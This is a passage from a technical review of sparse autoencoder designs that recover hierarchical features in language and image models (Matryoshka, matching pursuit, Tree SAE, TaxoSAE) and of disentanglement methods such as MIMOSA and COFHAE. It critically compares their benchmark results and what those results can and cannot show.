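With 65,000 latents, of which 40 to 200 were active on average, Matryoshka SAEs did best on all four of these metrics. They led other designs by 30% to 40% on absorption and spurious correlation removal. The paper also ranks them best at sparse probing, which tests whether a single latent can identify a concept, although the online summary of *SAEBench* calls them only "near best".

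As the SAEs grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption got only slightly worse in Matryoshka SAEs but much worse in every other design. Matryoshka SAEs also generally scored higher on spurious correlation removal as width increased, while most other designs scored lower. This is the pattern to expect if the other designs use their extra latents to absorb and split general features.

The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs shrank or disappeared at smaller widths. They were often no better than the others when more than 200 latents were active, and they reconstructed activations less accurately than several other designs when fewer than 100 were active. On Pythia-160M they were no better at removing spurious correlations, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and gender less clearly. *SAEBench* is not an independent replication of the original results, because both papers used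 the same benchmark and the same layer of Gemma. An SAE can also score well on the benchmark's metrics other than absorption by separating concepts cleanly, without representing how those concepts are nested.

### Balancing absorption and hedging

Absorption and hedging change the parent latent's encoder vector in opposite directions. Absorption gives it a negative component along each child, while hedging gives it a positive one. Chanin and colleagues therefore proposed weighting the prefixes so that these errors cancel out. If βₘ is the weight of prefix m, the loss becomes

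L(h) = Σₘ βₘ ‖h − ĥₘ‖²

plus any sparsity penalty, which has the same weights. Setting every weight to 1 gives an ordinary Matryoshka SAE, and setting all but the last to 0 gives a standard SAE.

They tested this on artificial data with one parent and three children, each present in 15% of the parent's inputs. The only short prefix contained a single latent. A weight of 0 led to absorption, a very large weight led to hedging, and a weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect result. Training started from the correct answer, so the experiment shows which weights keep the SAE there, but not whether it would get there from a random start. In the animal example, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 reduces the best tilt towards dogs from 0.17 to about 0.08, before accounting for the sparsity penalty.

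A single weight can't balance hedging and absorption for every child, because a common child causes more hedging than a rare one. When Chanin and colleagues made the three children present in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, the best weight was about 0.17. Even then, the parent latent hedged slightly towards the most common child and was slightly absorbed by the rarest. A separate weight for each latent might work better, but the researchers left this for future work.

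They also trained weighted SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with five prefixes ranging from 128 to 32,768 latents. The full SAE had weight 1, and each shorter prefix had a fixed fraction of the weight of the next longer one. With a fraction of about 0.75, which gives the shortest prefix a weight of 0.32, the weighted SAE did better than both a standard SAE and an ordinary Matryoshka SAE on targeted probe perturbation, feature splitting and sparse probing. Absorption remained low. But spurious correlation removal worked better when the shorter prefixes had more weight. The researchers couldn't explain this, since spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation should measure much the same thing.

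In an earlier variant, Bussmann and colleagues stopped the longer prefixes from influencing how the earlier latents train, which has the same effect as giving the short prefixes unlimited weight. Absorption fell when few latents were active, but sparse probing and spurious correlation removal got worse, as expected from hedging.

### Matching pursuit SAEs

A standard encoder computes all its latents at once. Matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing, chooses them one by one. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built an SAE around it. The encoder keeps track of a residual r, the part of the activation it hasn't yet reconstructed. At the start r is the activation itself, apart from a fixed offset, and the encoder then repeats three steps:

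1. Compute the match dⱼ · r between the residual and every decoder vector dⱼ, and pick the latent with the largest match.
2. Add that match to the latent's activation.
3. Subtract (dⱼ · r)dⱼ from the residual.

The encoder stops after a set number of steps or when the residual is small enough. Because the residual depends on the features it has already picked, the encoder can detect a feature that becomes clear only after it has subtracted a stronger one. A standard encoder, which applies a single linear map and a threshold, can't do this.

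Costa and colleagues designed the method for features that are conditionally orthogonal. Each feature belongs to a level of the hierarchy, and the condition is

dᵢ · dⱼ = 0 whenever i and j are on different levels

Features on the same level may overlap. The animal example meets this condition, with v on the upper level and r1 and r2 on the lower one. The condition would fail if the dog feature were v + r1, so it applies to what distinguishes a child from its parent. It is also stricter than the result by Park and colleagues on which it is based, because it requires what distinguishes dogs to be perpendicular to unrelated general features such as "vehicle" as well as to "animal".

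The algorithm encourages this structure but doesn't enforce it. After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the decoder vector just used, because the encoder has subtracted all of the residual's component along it. But later steps can bring back a component along an earlier vector. Suppose the activation is v + 0.3r1 and the SAE has two latents, with decoder vectors v and (v + r1)/√2. The encoder picks v first, leaving 0.3r1. It then picks the combined latent, which leaves −0.15v + 0.15r1, so the residual again has a component along v. Costa and colleagues found that in practice residuals were often nearly perpendicular to all the decoder vectors already used.

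### The best match need not be the most general

If the decoder vectors are v, r1 and r2, the activation for a dog matches v and r1 equally, at 1 each. The encoder picks one, then the other, and reconstructs the activation perfectly, but because the two are tied, the order doesn't show which is the parent. If the parent's component were weaker than the child's, as in the earlier variation where it was 0.3, the encoder would pick the child first. The order depends on how strong each feature is in the activation, which need not match how general it is.

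If the SAE also has the combined vector (v + r1)/√2, that vector's match with a dog is √2, or about 1.41. The encoder selects it over "animal" and finishes in one step, producing the absorbed code, in which the animal latent is inactive. The encoder selects v instead only when the child's component is less than about 41% as strong as the parent's. Greedy selection therefore doesn't rule out absorption, and whether it occurs depends on which decoder vectors the SAE learns.

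### Tests of matching pursuit SAEs

Costa and colleagues adapted the artificial tree of Bussmann and colleagues. It has 11 parents, three of which have three children each. Features on different levels are perpendicular, and the researchers varied the correlation between siblings from 0 to 0.9. They then compared the similarities among the learned decoder vectors, within and between levels, with those among the true vectors.

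When the correlation between sibling features was 0 or 0.3, the matching pursuit SAE recovered every feature and its strength. At 0.6, it only partly recovered the sibling correlations. At 0.9, all the designs did worse, and matching pursuit kept the levels of the hierarchy separate but lost the similarity between siblings. The standard SAEs absorbed parent features at every correlation level, although they captured some of the similarity between siblings.

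Matryoshka SAEs usually kept the levels apart but gave siblings negative similarities, as the hedging calculation above predicts. They also failed in two of the four runs that the paper shows for uncorrelated siblings. Bussmann and colleagues reported clean recovery on a similar tree, but they trained for 40,000 steps, whereas Costa and colleagues trained for 15,000 and let the strength of each feature vary.

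The comparison also gave matching pursuit an advantage that has little to do with picking latents in order. The researchers trained the other SAEs to match the true average of 1.36 active features per input. The matching pursuit SAE had no such target and kept adding latents until the residual was small or the set of active latents stopped changing. Its loss therefore didn't directly reward merging a parent and child into one latent. The varying feature strengths also discouraged merging, since one combined vector can't reproduce every ratio of parent to child. Training the other designs without a sparsity target, or matching pursuit with a strict limit on steps, would help separate these effects.

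Most of the remaining experiments used image models. Costa and colleagues trained SAEs on the final layers of four models (CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT), with 25 times as many latents as entries in the activation. For the same number of active latents, matching pursuit explained more of the variance in all four. Its error never rises as the encoder takes more steps, so researchers can choose the number of active latents after training. SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active sometimes got worse when the researchers changed that number.

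The decoder vectors of the matching pursuit SAEs overlapped more overall than those of standard SAEs, but the ones active on the same input overlapped less. Costa and colleagues read this as evidence of conditional orthogonality. However, absorption would produce the same pattern. If the vectors for dogs and cats each absorb "animal", they overlap with each other and with the separate "animal" vector, but only one of the three is ever active at a time. The vision experiments also limited the number of active latents, which again rewards combining features.

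In models that represent images and captions in a shared space, standard SAEs mostly learned latents that responded either to images or to text. Matching pursuit produced many more that responded to both. This could be useful, but it doesn't test hierarchy, and none of the vision experiments compared the latents with a known taxonomy. Costa and colleagues say they don't intend the design as a superior SAE, and that it may work poorly for flat or heavily entangled features. Later tests with known hierarchies gave less favourable results.

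### What is missing for a tree

Neither Matryoshka SAEs nor matching pursuit identifies a latent's parent. A Matryoshka SAE puts all its latents in a single order. A latent's position in that order is at best a rough guide to its level in the hierarchy, and it doesn't link "dog" to "animal". Matching pursuit orders latents separately for each input, so the order can differ between two pictures of the same dog.

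These designs can make a later search for edges easier. An SAE that avoids absorption restores the "animal" latent's activation coverage of dogs, although unrelated latents can also have high coverage.

Bussmann and colleagues drew trees of latents from a series of standard SAEs of increasing width. Starting from a latent in a small SAE, they looked for latents with similar activations in a larger one, linked pairs whose similarity score exceeded 0.6, and repeated the search from each latent they found. Some latents qualified for several parents, but the trees show only the closest one to make them easier to read. The researchers caution that these trees illustrate possible cases of absorption and don't represent the model's full structure.

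## Sparse autoencoders with explicit parent and child links

Some newer SAEs build the tree into the model by giving each latent a designated parent, so there is no need to search for links afterwards. The designs differ in how they assign parents and in whether a latent can fire when its parent doesn't.

In the stricter designs, a gate sets a child's activation to zero whenever its parent is inactive. A dog latent linked to "animal" can then fire only when the animal latent does. But the gate opens at any positive activation, so the parent could fire weakly while the child supplied most of the parent's direction. Errors also accumulate along the tree. If each parent wrongly stayed inactive on 5% of the inputs where it should fire, and these errors were independent, the gates would wrongly silence a latent with three ancestors on about 14% of its inputs.

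### A small autoencoder for every parent

Muchane and colleagues start from an ordinary top-level SAE and attach a small second SAE to each of its latents. The small SAE runs only when its top-level latent is active. The reconstruction is

ĥ = Σⱼ (zⱼdⱼ + UⱼSⱼ(Pⱼh))

where the sum runs over the k active top-level latents. The term zⱼdⱼ is the parent's own contribution. The matrix Pⱼ compresses the activation to four or eight numbers, Sⱼ is the small SAE, and Uⱼ maps its output back to full size. Each small SAE has 16 or 64 latents and keeps only the most active one. For a dog, the animal latent would add v and its small SAE would add r1.

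The links never change, because each small SAE belongs to one top-level latent from the start. Training determines only what the parent and its children represent. Siblings can't fire together, which suits mutually exclusive concepts such as dogs and cats but not concepts that overlap.

The design also reduces the benefit of absorption between a parent and its own child, because the limit k counts only top-level latents. An animal latent and its dog child together count once toward k, the same as a single latent for v + r1, so absorption would avoid little more than a small sparsity penalty. But another top-level latent could still represent dogs and keep the animal latent inactive on them, since no gate connects the two.

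The loss also includes the error of the top-level reconstruction alone, weighted by 0.1. Without this term, the top-level latents could end up only turning the small SAEs on and off. Another penalty discourages top-level latents from overlapping. Muchane and colleagues found that this penalty kept latents from dying but made no obvious difference to how interpretable they were.

The SAE with parent and child links was trained on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed the activations better than a standard SAE with the same number of top-level latents. Some of this gain is to be expected, because each of the 32 active top-level latents can also activate a child latent. Absorption on the first-letter task was lower than in the standard SAE and rose more slowly with width.

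Another test looked for duplicate latents that serve the same function in different languages. The researchers had a language model translate 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, then compared the eight most active latents on the last token of each version. In the SAE with parent and child links, the English and French versions shared about 3.8 of the eight latents on average, compared with 3.1 in the standard SAE.

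The evidence for hierarchy itself consists of examples. A "marriage" latent has children for divorce and engagement, and an "airports" latent has one for American airports. A "Bay Area" latent has a child for Stanford, which is a place within the Bay Area rather than a type of it, so even a sensible link need not connect a category to a subcategory. The published examples from layer 20 show only cases where the child was strongly active.

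Results on Gemma's unembedding vectors give a less selective picture, as the child was often almost inactive. For the word "Chicago", a latent for large cities fired strongly, but its selected child, which responded mainly to Madrid and Barcelona, barely fired. A latent for American states did have an active child, for the Midwest. The unembedding experiment also needed whitening to produce meaningful latents, whereas the layer 20 experiment used ordinary distances.

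In *Digging Deeper*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) use the same gating in image classifiers that make their predictions through named concepts. They train a classifier with labels for coarse concepts only, then split its internal representation of each concept into two further levels, such as "apple" and "red apple". On artificial kitchen scenes, the classifier's average ROC-AUC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking) was 0.80 for the upper discovered level and 0.79 for the lower. These averages include only discovered concepts that matched a known concept with a score above 0.7.

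### Several autoencoders trained with their links

In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) treat feature splitting as useful evidence of a hierarchy. They train four SAEs on the same activations, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents, and link each latent to at most one parent latent in the next smaller SAE. Every 5,000 training steps, they assign each latent the parent whose encoder vector is most similar to its own. The 20% of latents with the weakest matches get no parent.

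There is no gate, so a child can fire when its parent doesn't. The loss instead asks each parent's contribution to match the combined contribution of its children:

‖f_p − Σ f_c‖²

This term has a weight of 0.01. In addition, training randomly replaces a parent's contribution with that of its children when computing the reconstruction, at a stated rate of 5%. (The printed formula would replace it 95% of the time, presumably by mistake.)

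A child here means something different from a child in Muchane and colleagues' design. Each of the four SAEs has to reconstruct the whole activation by itself, so the larger SAE has to represent a dog as v + r1, not just r1. If the parent contributes v, the mismatch is r1, and the loss pulls the two levels together even though the child should be more specific. Plain animals also need a child, or the parent would have nothing to match on those inputs. One advantage is that the parent and child don't compete to be active, because each SAE has its own sparsity target of 50 active latents.

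On layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, the method produced a general latent for time with children for daily and longer timescales. The daily latent had children for "today" and "tonight", for "day", and for parts of the day such as "morning". Luo and colleagues caution that these labels simplify what the latents respond to and that exceptions may exist.

They compared the jointly trained tree with one built from four independently trained SAEs, using the same rule to choose parents. Joint training gave higher coverage and brought each parent's firing pattern closer to the combined pattern of its children. Removing the matching term raised the distance between these patterns from 21.3 to 29.7, while removing the random replacements raised it by only 0.9. The training loss rewards almost exactly this agreement, so the improvement is weak evidence that the links are meaningful. In a more independent test,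 they gave a language model the strongest examples for a parent and a child and asked whether the two had a valid hierarchical relationship. The model answered yes more often for the jointly trained tree.

At the largest size, the linked SAE scored 0.922 on absorption (higher is better), compared with 0.844 for a standard SAE. At the smallest size, the standard SAE did slightly better. Most other benchmark scores were close, but the linked SAEs did slightly worse on spurious correlation removal and RAVEL at the largest size.

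Luo and colleagues also found that the activations of sibling latents tended to cluster, and took this as a sign that the hierarchy exists in the model's geometry. But the method chooses parents by similarity, so two children of the same parent are likely to be similar even if their links to the parent have no meaning.

### Why activation coverage is not enough

Cao and colleagues developed Tree SAE because coverage can link unrelated latents as parent and child, such as the "time" latent and the one for political parties. This happens because the usual definition of coverage counts even very faint activations of the parent. The dense latent covers almost everything but has no clear meaning, and its decoder vector is close to the first principal component of the activations. Cao and colleagues found similar false pairs in a Matryoshka SAE, including one with 98% coverage.

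Their remedy is to require that both decoder vectors also point towards the child concept. If c is the true direction of the child concept, with length 1, the reconstruction score is

S = min(c · d_child, c · d_parent)

In the animal example, the activation for a dog is v + r1, so c is (v + r1)/√2. The parent vector v and the child vector r1 each have a cosine of 0.71 with c. An unrelated parent, such as a latent for vehicles, would have a cosine of 0, no matter how often it fired on dogs.

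Nobody knows c for a latent in a language model, so Cao and colleagues estimate it with a linear probe. They train the probe to separate the tokens on which the child latent fires from all other tokens, then use the probe's weight vector as c. They don't use the child's encoder vector, which would be easier to obtain, because they calculate that training makes it nearly perpendicular to the parent's decoder vector, even for genuine parent-child pairs.

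The probe can have the same problem. In the animal example, r1 alone is enough to separate dogs from everything else, including plain animals and cats. The probe with the widest margin between the groups is exactly r1, which would give the genuine parent a score of 0. A cruder probe, the average dog activation minus the average of all other activations, would point along 0.80v + r1 − 0.04r2 and have a cosine of 0.62 with the parent. The score therefore depends on how the researchers train the probe.

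The probes separated Cao and colleagues' cases well. Two genuine children of the time latent had high scores, and the political latent had a much lower score. The dense latent ranked low among the latents aligned with its supposed children.

Coverage is still necessary for choosing a parent. The probe for a "Monday" latent matched a latent for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" slightly better than it matched the time latent. With alignment alone, the prefix latent would have become the parent, although Monday isn't a kind of prefix.

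### Tree SAE

Tree SAE divides its latents into two or four layers. Each latent has one parent, which is either a latent in any earlier layer or a root that is always active. A parent latent gates its children. The loss trains each layer and all earlier ones to reconstruct the activation together. This is the Matryoshka loss with the layers as prefixes, so the new parts are the gate and the assignment of parents.

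Cao and colleagues analyse this loss for one parent and one child. Under an ordinary reconstruction loss, reconstruction can be perfect even if the child supplies the whole concept and the parent is unrelated to it. The cumulative loss penalises such a parent, because the parent's layer also has to reconstruct the activation before the child's contribution is added. With a single child, the loss would be lowest if the parent copied the child's concept. A parent with several children can't copy all of them, so training should move it towards what they share, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

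A fixed assignment would leave many children under parents that rarely fire, where they would learn nothing. Tree SAE therefore reassigns latents that have been inactive for 10 million tokens. It adds up the training loss on each parent's inputs and gives more children to parents with higher totals. For example, if three parents have accumulated losses of 60, 30 and 10 and there are six children to distribute, the algorithm gives them four, two and zero children, so each child accounts for a loss of 15.

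This rule assigns children based on where there is error to reduce rather than on meaning, so similarity of meaning has to develop afterwards through training. Halfway through training, the algorithm attaches all remaining dead latents to the root so they can fire freely.

In one test with four layers, reassignment almost eliminated dead latents by step 40,000, whereas 8% of the third layer's latents were dead without it. Cao and colleagues still list as a limitation that their design has more dead latents than other SAEs. They attribute this to the rigid tree and suggest a softer gate.

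### The comparison on GPT-2 small

Cao and colleagues compared four designs on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, each with about 24,000 latents. They set the average number of active latents to between 32 and 80, except in the matching pursuit SAE, which had only an upper limit and could stop before reaching it. The table shows the general pattern of the results.

| Design | Absorption and splitting | Reconstruction | Valid parent-child pairs |
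|---|---|---|---|
| Tree SAE | Low | Second best | Most |
| Matryoshka SAE | Low | Worse than Tree SAE | Fewer |
| TopK SAE | Higher | Worse than Tree SAE | Fewer |
| Matching pursuit SAE | Highest | Best | Fewer |

Tree SAE and the Matryoshka SAE were also about equally interpretable, and their decoder vectors overlapped less than those of the other two designs. With 6,000 latents, Tree SAE was better than the Matryoshka SAE on absorption and splitting, but with 49,000 there was little difference.

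Matching pursuit's results differ sharply from those in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, where it recovered an artificial tree better than the other designs. Features on different levels of that tree were perpendicular, but GPT-2's may not be. Matching pursuit had good reconstruction but high absorption, as we would expect if it often picked a combined vector such as v + r1 instead of the parent's vector.

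To count valid pairs, Cao and colleagues sampled 100 parents from the more active half of each SAE's latents. They found candidate children by coverage and, for Tree SAE, separately by following its stored links. They then trained a probe for each child and accepted the pair if both latents were among the five most aligned with the probe. Tree SAE had substantially more valid pairs whichever way the candidates were found, and its stored links were slightly more reliable than the links found by coverage.

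The test somewhat favours Tree SAE, since its loss optimises for the condition the test measures. The researchers also chose the version of the coverage search that worked best on Tree SAE. The gap between Tree SAE and the Matryoshka SAE is more informative, because the two designs had the same layer sizes, similar sparsity in each layer and the same kind of loss. The gate and the reassignment therefore probably account for much of the gain.

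Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they weren't just copies of one another. Tree SAE's gate enforces coverage, but its loss only encourages the reconstruction condition, and some stored links failed it.

### TaxoSAE and a taxonomy chosen in advance

*TaxoSAE* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a taxonomy supplied by the researchers and trains one SAE for each level, starting with the most specific. The first SAE takes the language model's activation as input and has a reserved latent for each bottom-level concept, such as "cow". The second takes the first one's reconstruction as input and has reserved latents for broader groups, such as "mammal". The third does the same for "vertebrate" and its alternative. Each SAE also has 10,000 latents without assigned meanings.

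The labels name only the bottom-level concept. To get a target for the next level, the method adds up the probabilities that the first SAE assigns to each group's members. If the group containing "cow", "antelope" and "bat" has the largest total, the target is "mammal". The loss trains the mammal latent to be the most active at its level. This links the levels softly, without a gate. Other loss terms train the SAEs to answer factual questions from the reserved latents and to keep the concept separate from the rest of the question.

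Guo and colleagues tested the method on a taxonomy of animals and a taxonomy of biographical facts, each with 18 bottom-level concepts and six groups. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 small on questions about the facts and the links between levels, so the network had already learned the taxonomy when they used SAEs to look for it.

The table shows how often the most active reserved latent was the correct one for questions about the upper levels, which the SAEs hadn't seen in training. The best baseline in each case used unsupervised latents selected to distinguish the same concepts.

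| Question about | Level tested | TaxoSAE, biography | Best baseline | TaxoSAE, animals | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A group | Group | 69.8% | 61.4% | 47.9% | 22.5% |
| A group | Top | 92.0% | 60.7% | 86.6% | 64.7% |
| A top-level concept | Top | 87.8% | 69.2% | 50.6% | 45.4% |

The animal taxonomy has only two top-level concepts, so 50.6% is about what random guessing would give. TaxoSAE did well at placing a group such as mammals under the right top-level concept, but poorly at identifying that concept when its name appeared in the question.

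The researchers also edited the latents to see whether the model's answers changed. For example, if they replace "cow" with "eagle", the model should answer that feathers cover the animal's body. In the biography data, replacing a bottom-level concept produced the answer that fit the new concept 84.7% of the time, compared with 81.8% for the selected unsupervised latents. Replacing a whole group worked 41.8% of the time, compared with 16.3% for the best baseline. In the animal data, replacing a group worked only slightly more often than the baseline, at 27.6% compared with 25.5%.

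Switching off a concept was more precise. The model then correctly answered at most 2% of questions about that concept, but 91% to 100% of other questions. Switching off unsupervised latents for animal groups reduced accuracy on other questions to 43%.

### Would these designs find a tree anywhere?

A common objection is that an autoencoder built to return a tree will return one even if the network doesn't contain it. Gating strengthens this objection because it guarantees that every child satisfies the coverage condition.

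Suppose a network represents "sports" and "French" as two independent, perpendicular features, s and f, each present in 10% of inputs. A gated SAE could put a child with decoder vector f under a sports latent. That child would fire only on the 1% of inputs that are French texts about sports, with perfect coverage. It would look like a sensible specialisation of sports, although the network represents only the two separate features. In Muchane and colleagues' design, this arrangement also frees one of the k places, because children don't count towards k.

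The reconstruction condition wouldn't detect the problem. A probe for French sports texts has to use both features, and the probe with the widest margin points along f + s. The parent and child vectors each have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with that direction. Meeting both conditions can therefore show that a parent and child contribute to the same inputs, but not that the network represents the child as a separate concept.

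Muchane and colleagues rely mainly on Park and colleagues' findings about how models arrange categories, and on the examples they found themselves. They also cite Switch SAEs, an earlier design that saves computation by sending each input to one of several groups of latents. The latents in those groups did not cluster in any particular way, so routing alone doesn't produce families of related latents. The better reconstruction isn't evidence against the objection, because extra latents would improve reconstruction whether or not their parents were meaningful.

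*From Atoms to Trees* shows that joint training makes the links more consistent than training the SAEs independently. Both methods build a tree, however, so the comparison doesn't test whether the activations are hierarchical. Leaving some latents without a parent doesn't help much either, because the researchers fix that share at 20% in advance, and the other 80% get a parent even if no candidate is suitable. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the remaining mismatches come from the method or from activations that aren't hierarchical.

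The evidence for Tree SAE's links is stronger because the probe test is separate from the stored tree and some links fail it. Researchers can therefore use the test to compare how often different designs produce plausible parent-child pairs, although it can't exclude combinations such as French sports.

Guo and colleagues impose a taxonomy and don't claim to discover one, so the question is whether it fits the network. Identifying the right group for the 18 training animals is weak evidence that it does, because an SAE that can recognise each animal could learn to put cows and eagles in any group the researchers chose. Removing the loss that links the levels reduced performance to that of randomly chosen latents, but this only confirms that the SAEs need the supplied taxonomy.

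Animals left out of the SAEs' training data are a better test, because if the grouping were arbitrary, we wouldn't expect a beetle to activate the same latent as a honeybee. For 24 such animals, TaxoSAE assigned the correct group 63.9% of the time, compared with 26.0% for unsupervised latents and about 17% for guessing among six groups. This suggests that the network represents something the members of a group have in common. However, the researchers had fine-tuned the language model on the taxonomy, so the result doesn't show that a model without this fine-tuning would have the same structure.

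None of these replies can replace data whose true tree is known, or a comparison with random trees, which later independent audits provide.

### Concepts with two parents

All four designs give a latent at most one parent. A whale is both a mammal and a sea animal, and neither category contains the other. A strict tree can place "whale" under only one of them, or give it a separate latent under each.

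The choice also affects which parents can be absorbed. Suppose the activation for a whale is m + s + r, for "mammal", "sea animal" and what distinguishes whales. If the whale latent is a child of "mammal", it can't absorb "mammal", because the gate requires the mammal latent to fire. Nothing requires the sea-animal latent to fire, so the whale latent can learn s + r and absorb "sea animal". The sea-animal latent then stays off for whales, which reduces the number of active latents from three to two. Tree SAE's cumulative loss would discourage this if "sea animal" were in an earlier layer than "whale".

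Two copies of the whale latent would preserve both links, but in Tree SAE both would count towards the number of active latents. Muchane and colleagues' design could hold a copy under each parent without using more of the budget, but nothing would identify the two as the same concept. The matching term in *From Atoms to Trees* has a related difficulty, because it treats a parent as the sum of its children. If "whale" belonged only to "mammal", the sea-animal latent would have no child to account for whales.

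*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) avoids this restriction by defining a hierarchy as a directed graph without cycles, in which a concept can have several parents. The graph leaves out direct links to more distant ancestors, so a concept's grandparent cannot also be its parent.

*When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) describes an SAE that learns such a graph. In one example, a latent active at 484 positions has three parents, each active at between 92.8% and 97.7% of those positions. All three parents are active together at 91.3% of them. The child accounts for only 11.3%, 38.4% and 4.5% of the parents' activations, so each parent is more general than the child.

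Those figures would also fit a chain, which a tree can represent. By those figures, the parents fire at roughly 4,000, 1,200 and 10,000 positions, and the smallest set of positions could lie inside the next, and that one inside the largest. The paper reports that one of the parents helps predict the child's activity beyond what the other two contribute, so at least that parent isn't redundant, but the most specific parent in a chain would do the same. To show that a concept has two separate parents, researchers would also need inputs on which each parent fires without the other, such as texts about cows and texts about sharks.

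## Disentanglement methods and the assumptions a hierarchy needs

Disentanglement methods usually learn a new representation from data instead of reading an existing network's activations, and the best-known ones penalize statistical dependence between the representation's dimensions. A parent concept and its child are never independent, so a method for finding hierarchies needs a different penalty. It also needs assumptions about how the data was generated, because several different hierarchies can produce exactly the same data.

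### The independence penalty

The encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) gives each input a probability distribution over short vectors z, and the decoder rebuilds the input from one vector drawn from it. Let q(z) be the distribution of these vectors over the whole dataset, and let q(zⱼ) be the distribution of dimension j alone. The total correlation is

TC = KL( q(z) ‖ q(z₁) · q(z₂) · … · q(z_d) )

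where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution is from the second. The product is the distribution that z would have if its dimensions were independent.

Ross and Doshi-Velez explain that FactorVAE estimates this quantity by shuffling. It takes a batch of vectors and permutes each dimension's values separately across the inputs, which keeps the values but destroys any dependence between dimensions. A discriminator network learns to tell the real vectors from the shuffled ones, while the encoder learns to make them hard to tell apart. If the true factors vary independently, as position and size might in a set of synthetic images, this training can push each dimension towards one factor.

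In the animal example, dogs appear in 6% of all inputs, in 24% of inputs with an animal, and in none of the others. If "dog" and "animal" were independent, all three figures would be 6%, and 4.5% of inputs would contain a dog but no animal. Shuffling creates these impossible combinations, which a discriminator can easily recognise. A code with correct on/off dimensions for "animal" and "dog" has a total correlation of 0.13 bits. The penalty on this correct code is substantial, since the dog dimension carries only 0.33 bits of information.

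An encoder can avoid the penalty by switching the dog dimension on at random when no animal is present. Suppose this dimension is on for every dog and for a random 24% of inputs without an animal. The two dimensions are now independent, and reconstruction is still perfect if the decoder ignores the dog dimension whenever "animal" is off. But the dog dimension is on for 24% of all inputs, and three quarters of those contain no dog. The link between dog and animal is now present only in how the decoder uses the code.

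### Stacked layers are not levels of concepts

Some VAEs, such as the ladder VAE of 2016, have several layers of hidden variables. They draw a vector for the top layer, then draw each lower vector from a distribution that depends on the vector above it, and generate the input from the bottom layer.

The designer chooses the number of layers, and every dimension in every layer has a value for every input. Nothing makes a lower dimension exist only when a particular upper one is on. A model that stored an object's position in the top layer and its surface texture in a lower one would be ordered from coarse to fine, even though texture isn't a kind of position.

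### Data with nested factors

Ross and Doshi-Velez set out to learn hierarchies of nested factors from data alone. Earlier methods mostly handled shallow hierarchies that the user had to specify in advance, or needed labels for individual inputs. Ross and Doshi-Velez compare their representation to a settings menu, where sliders represent continuous variables and sets of radio buttons represent categorical ones. Choosing a button can reveal further sliders and buttons. In Spaceshapes, for example, choosing "ship" reveals a slider for its angle and buttons for the jet.

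Their other family of datasets, Chopsticks, can have a hierarchy of any depth. Each example starts as a straight line over 64 points, with a random slope, a random intercept, or both. A coin flip determines whether the line is chopped in the middle. If it is, the right half gets a random change in slope or intercept, and the process repeats on that half up to a maximum depth. The four variants vary the slope, the intercept, both, or one of the two chosen at random for each segment.

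In the slope variant with a maximum depth of 2, an unchopped line is described by its slope, and a chopped line also needs a change in slope. If we plot every example by these two numbers, the unchopped examples lie on the axis where the change is zero, and the chopped ones fill the plane around it. The parent is a one-dimensional patch of data inside the child's two-dimensional patch.

### MIMOSA and COFHAE

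MIMOSA, the algorithm that finds the tree, looks for patches of different dimension that lie inside one another:

1. It compresses the inputs with an ordinary autoencoder. For Spaceshapes, this reduces 4,096 pixels to 7 numbers.
2. For each point, it finds the 40 nearest neighbours and estimates how many directions account for nearly all of their variation. This number is the local dimension.
3. It groups neighbouring points into a patch if they have the same local dimension and nearly parallel directions. It then joins similar patches across gaps and discards small ones.
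4. It checks whether the points of a lower-dimensional patch lie close to a higher-dimensional one, relative to the spacing of points within the latter. If they do, the lower-dimensional patch becomes the parent.
5. It deletes links to more distant ancestors. If a patch still has several parents, it keeps only the closest.

Ordinary clustering wouldn't be enough, because it groups points that are near one another, and two patches can cross.

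The same idea would work on the animal example if feature strengths varied. Plain animals would lie on a line along v, dogs on a plane spanned by v and r1, and cats on a plane spanned by v and r2. If some dogs had only a weak r1 and some cats only a weak r2, the line would border both planes, so MIMOSA could place dogs and cats under "animal". If r1 always had a strength near 1, a gap would separate the line from the dogs, and MIMOSA could miss the link.

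COFHAE then trains an autoencoder that follows this tree. Its encoder produces a value for each continuous variable and a weight for each option of each categorical variable. It multiplies everything below an option by that option's weight, so variables on the branches not taken are close to zero. The loss is the sum of three terms: the reconstruction error, a penalty for placing an input on a different branch than MIMOSA did, and a penalty on dependence between continuous variables.

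COFHAE's dependence penalty shuffles each variable's values across inputs, as FactorVAE does, but only among inputs for which that variable is active. Shuffling over the whole batch would give some stars a moon phase, which the discriminator would immediately detect, so COFHAE shuffles phases only among moons. The penalty still assumes that continuous variables are independent once the category is known. Ross and Doshi-Velez call this a major assumption, but it is weaker than assuming independence across the whole dataset.

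### A score for nested variables

The measure of success is whether each true variable corresponds one-to-one with some learned dimension. One model predicts the learned dimension from the true variable, and another does the reverse. The match is the geometric mean of the shares of variance that the two models explain, so it can reach 1 only if the variable and the dimension determine each other. The score for a flat representation is the average of the best match for each true variable.

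The conditional score compares two variables only on inputs where both are active. It also lets different learned dimensions match the same true variable on different branches. In one COFHAE run on Spaceshapes, moons, stars and ships each had their own pair of position dimensions. The flat score was 0.79 because no single dimension tracked horizontal position for all three shapes, while the conditional score was 0.89. For jet length, the match fell from 0.98 under the flat score to 0.89 under the conditional score, because the flat score also counted as agreement the many images in which the true and learned variables were both inactive.

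### Results on nine datasets

The table shows how well MIMOSA recovered the trees of Spaceshapes and the eight Chopsticks datasets, averaged over five runs. Purity is the share of points in a learned branch that belong to the same true branch. The last column counts the insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn the learned tree into the true one.

| Data | Purity | Data kept | Tree edits needed |
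|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceshapes | 1.00 | 100% | 0 |
| Chopsticks, depth 2, all four variants | 1.00 | 94–99% | 0 |
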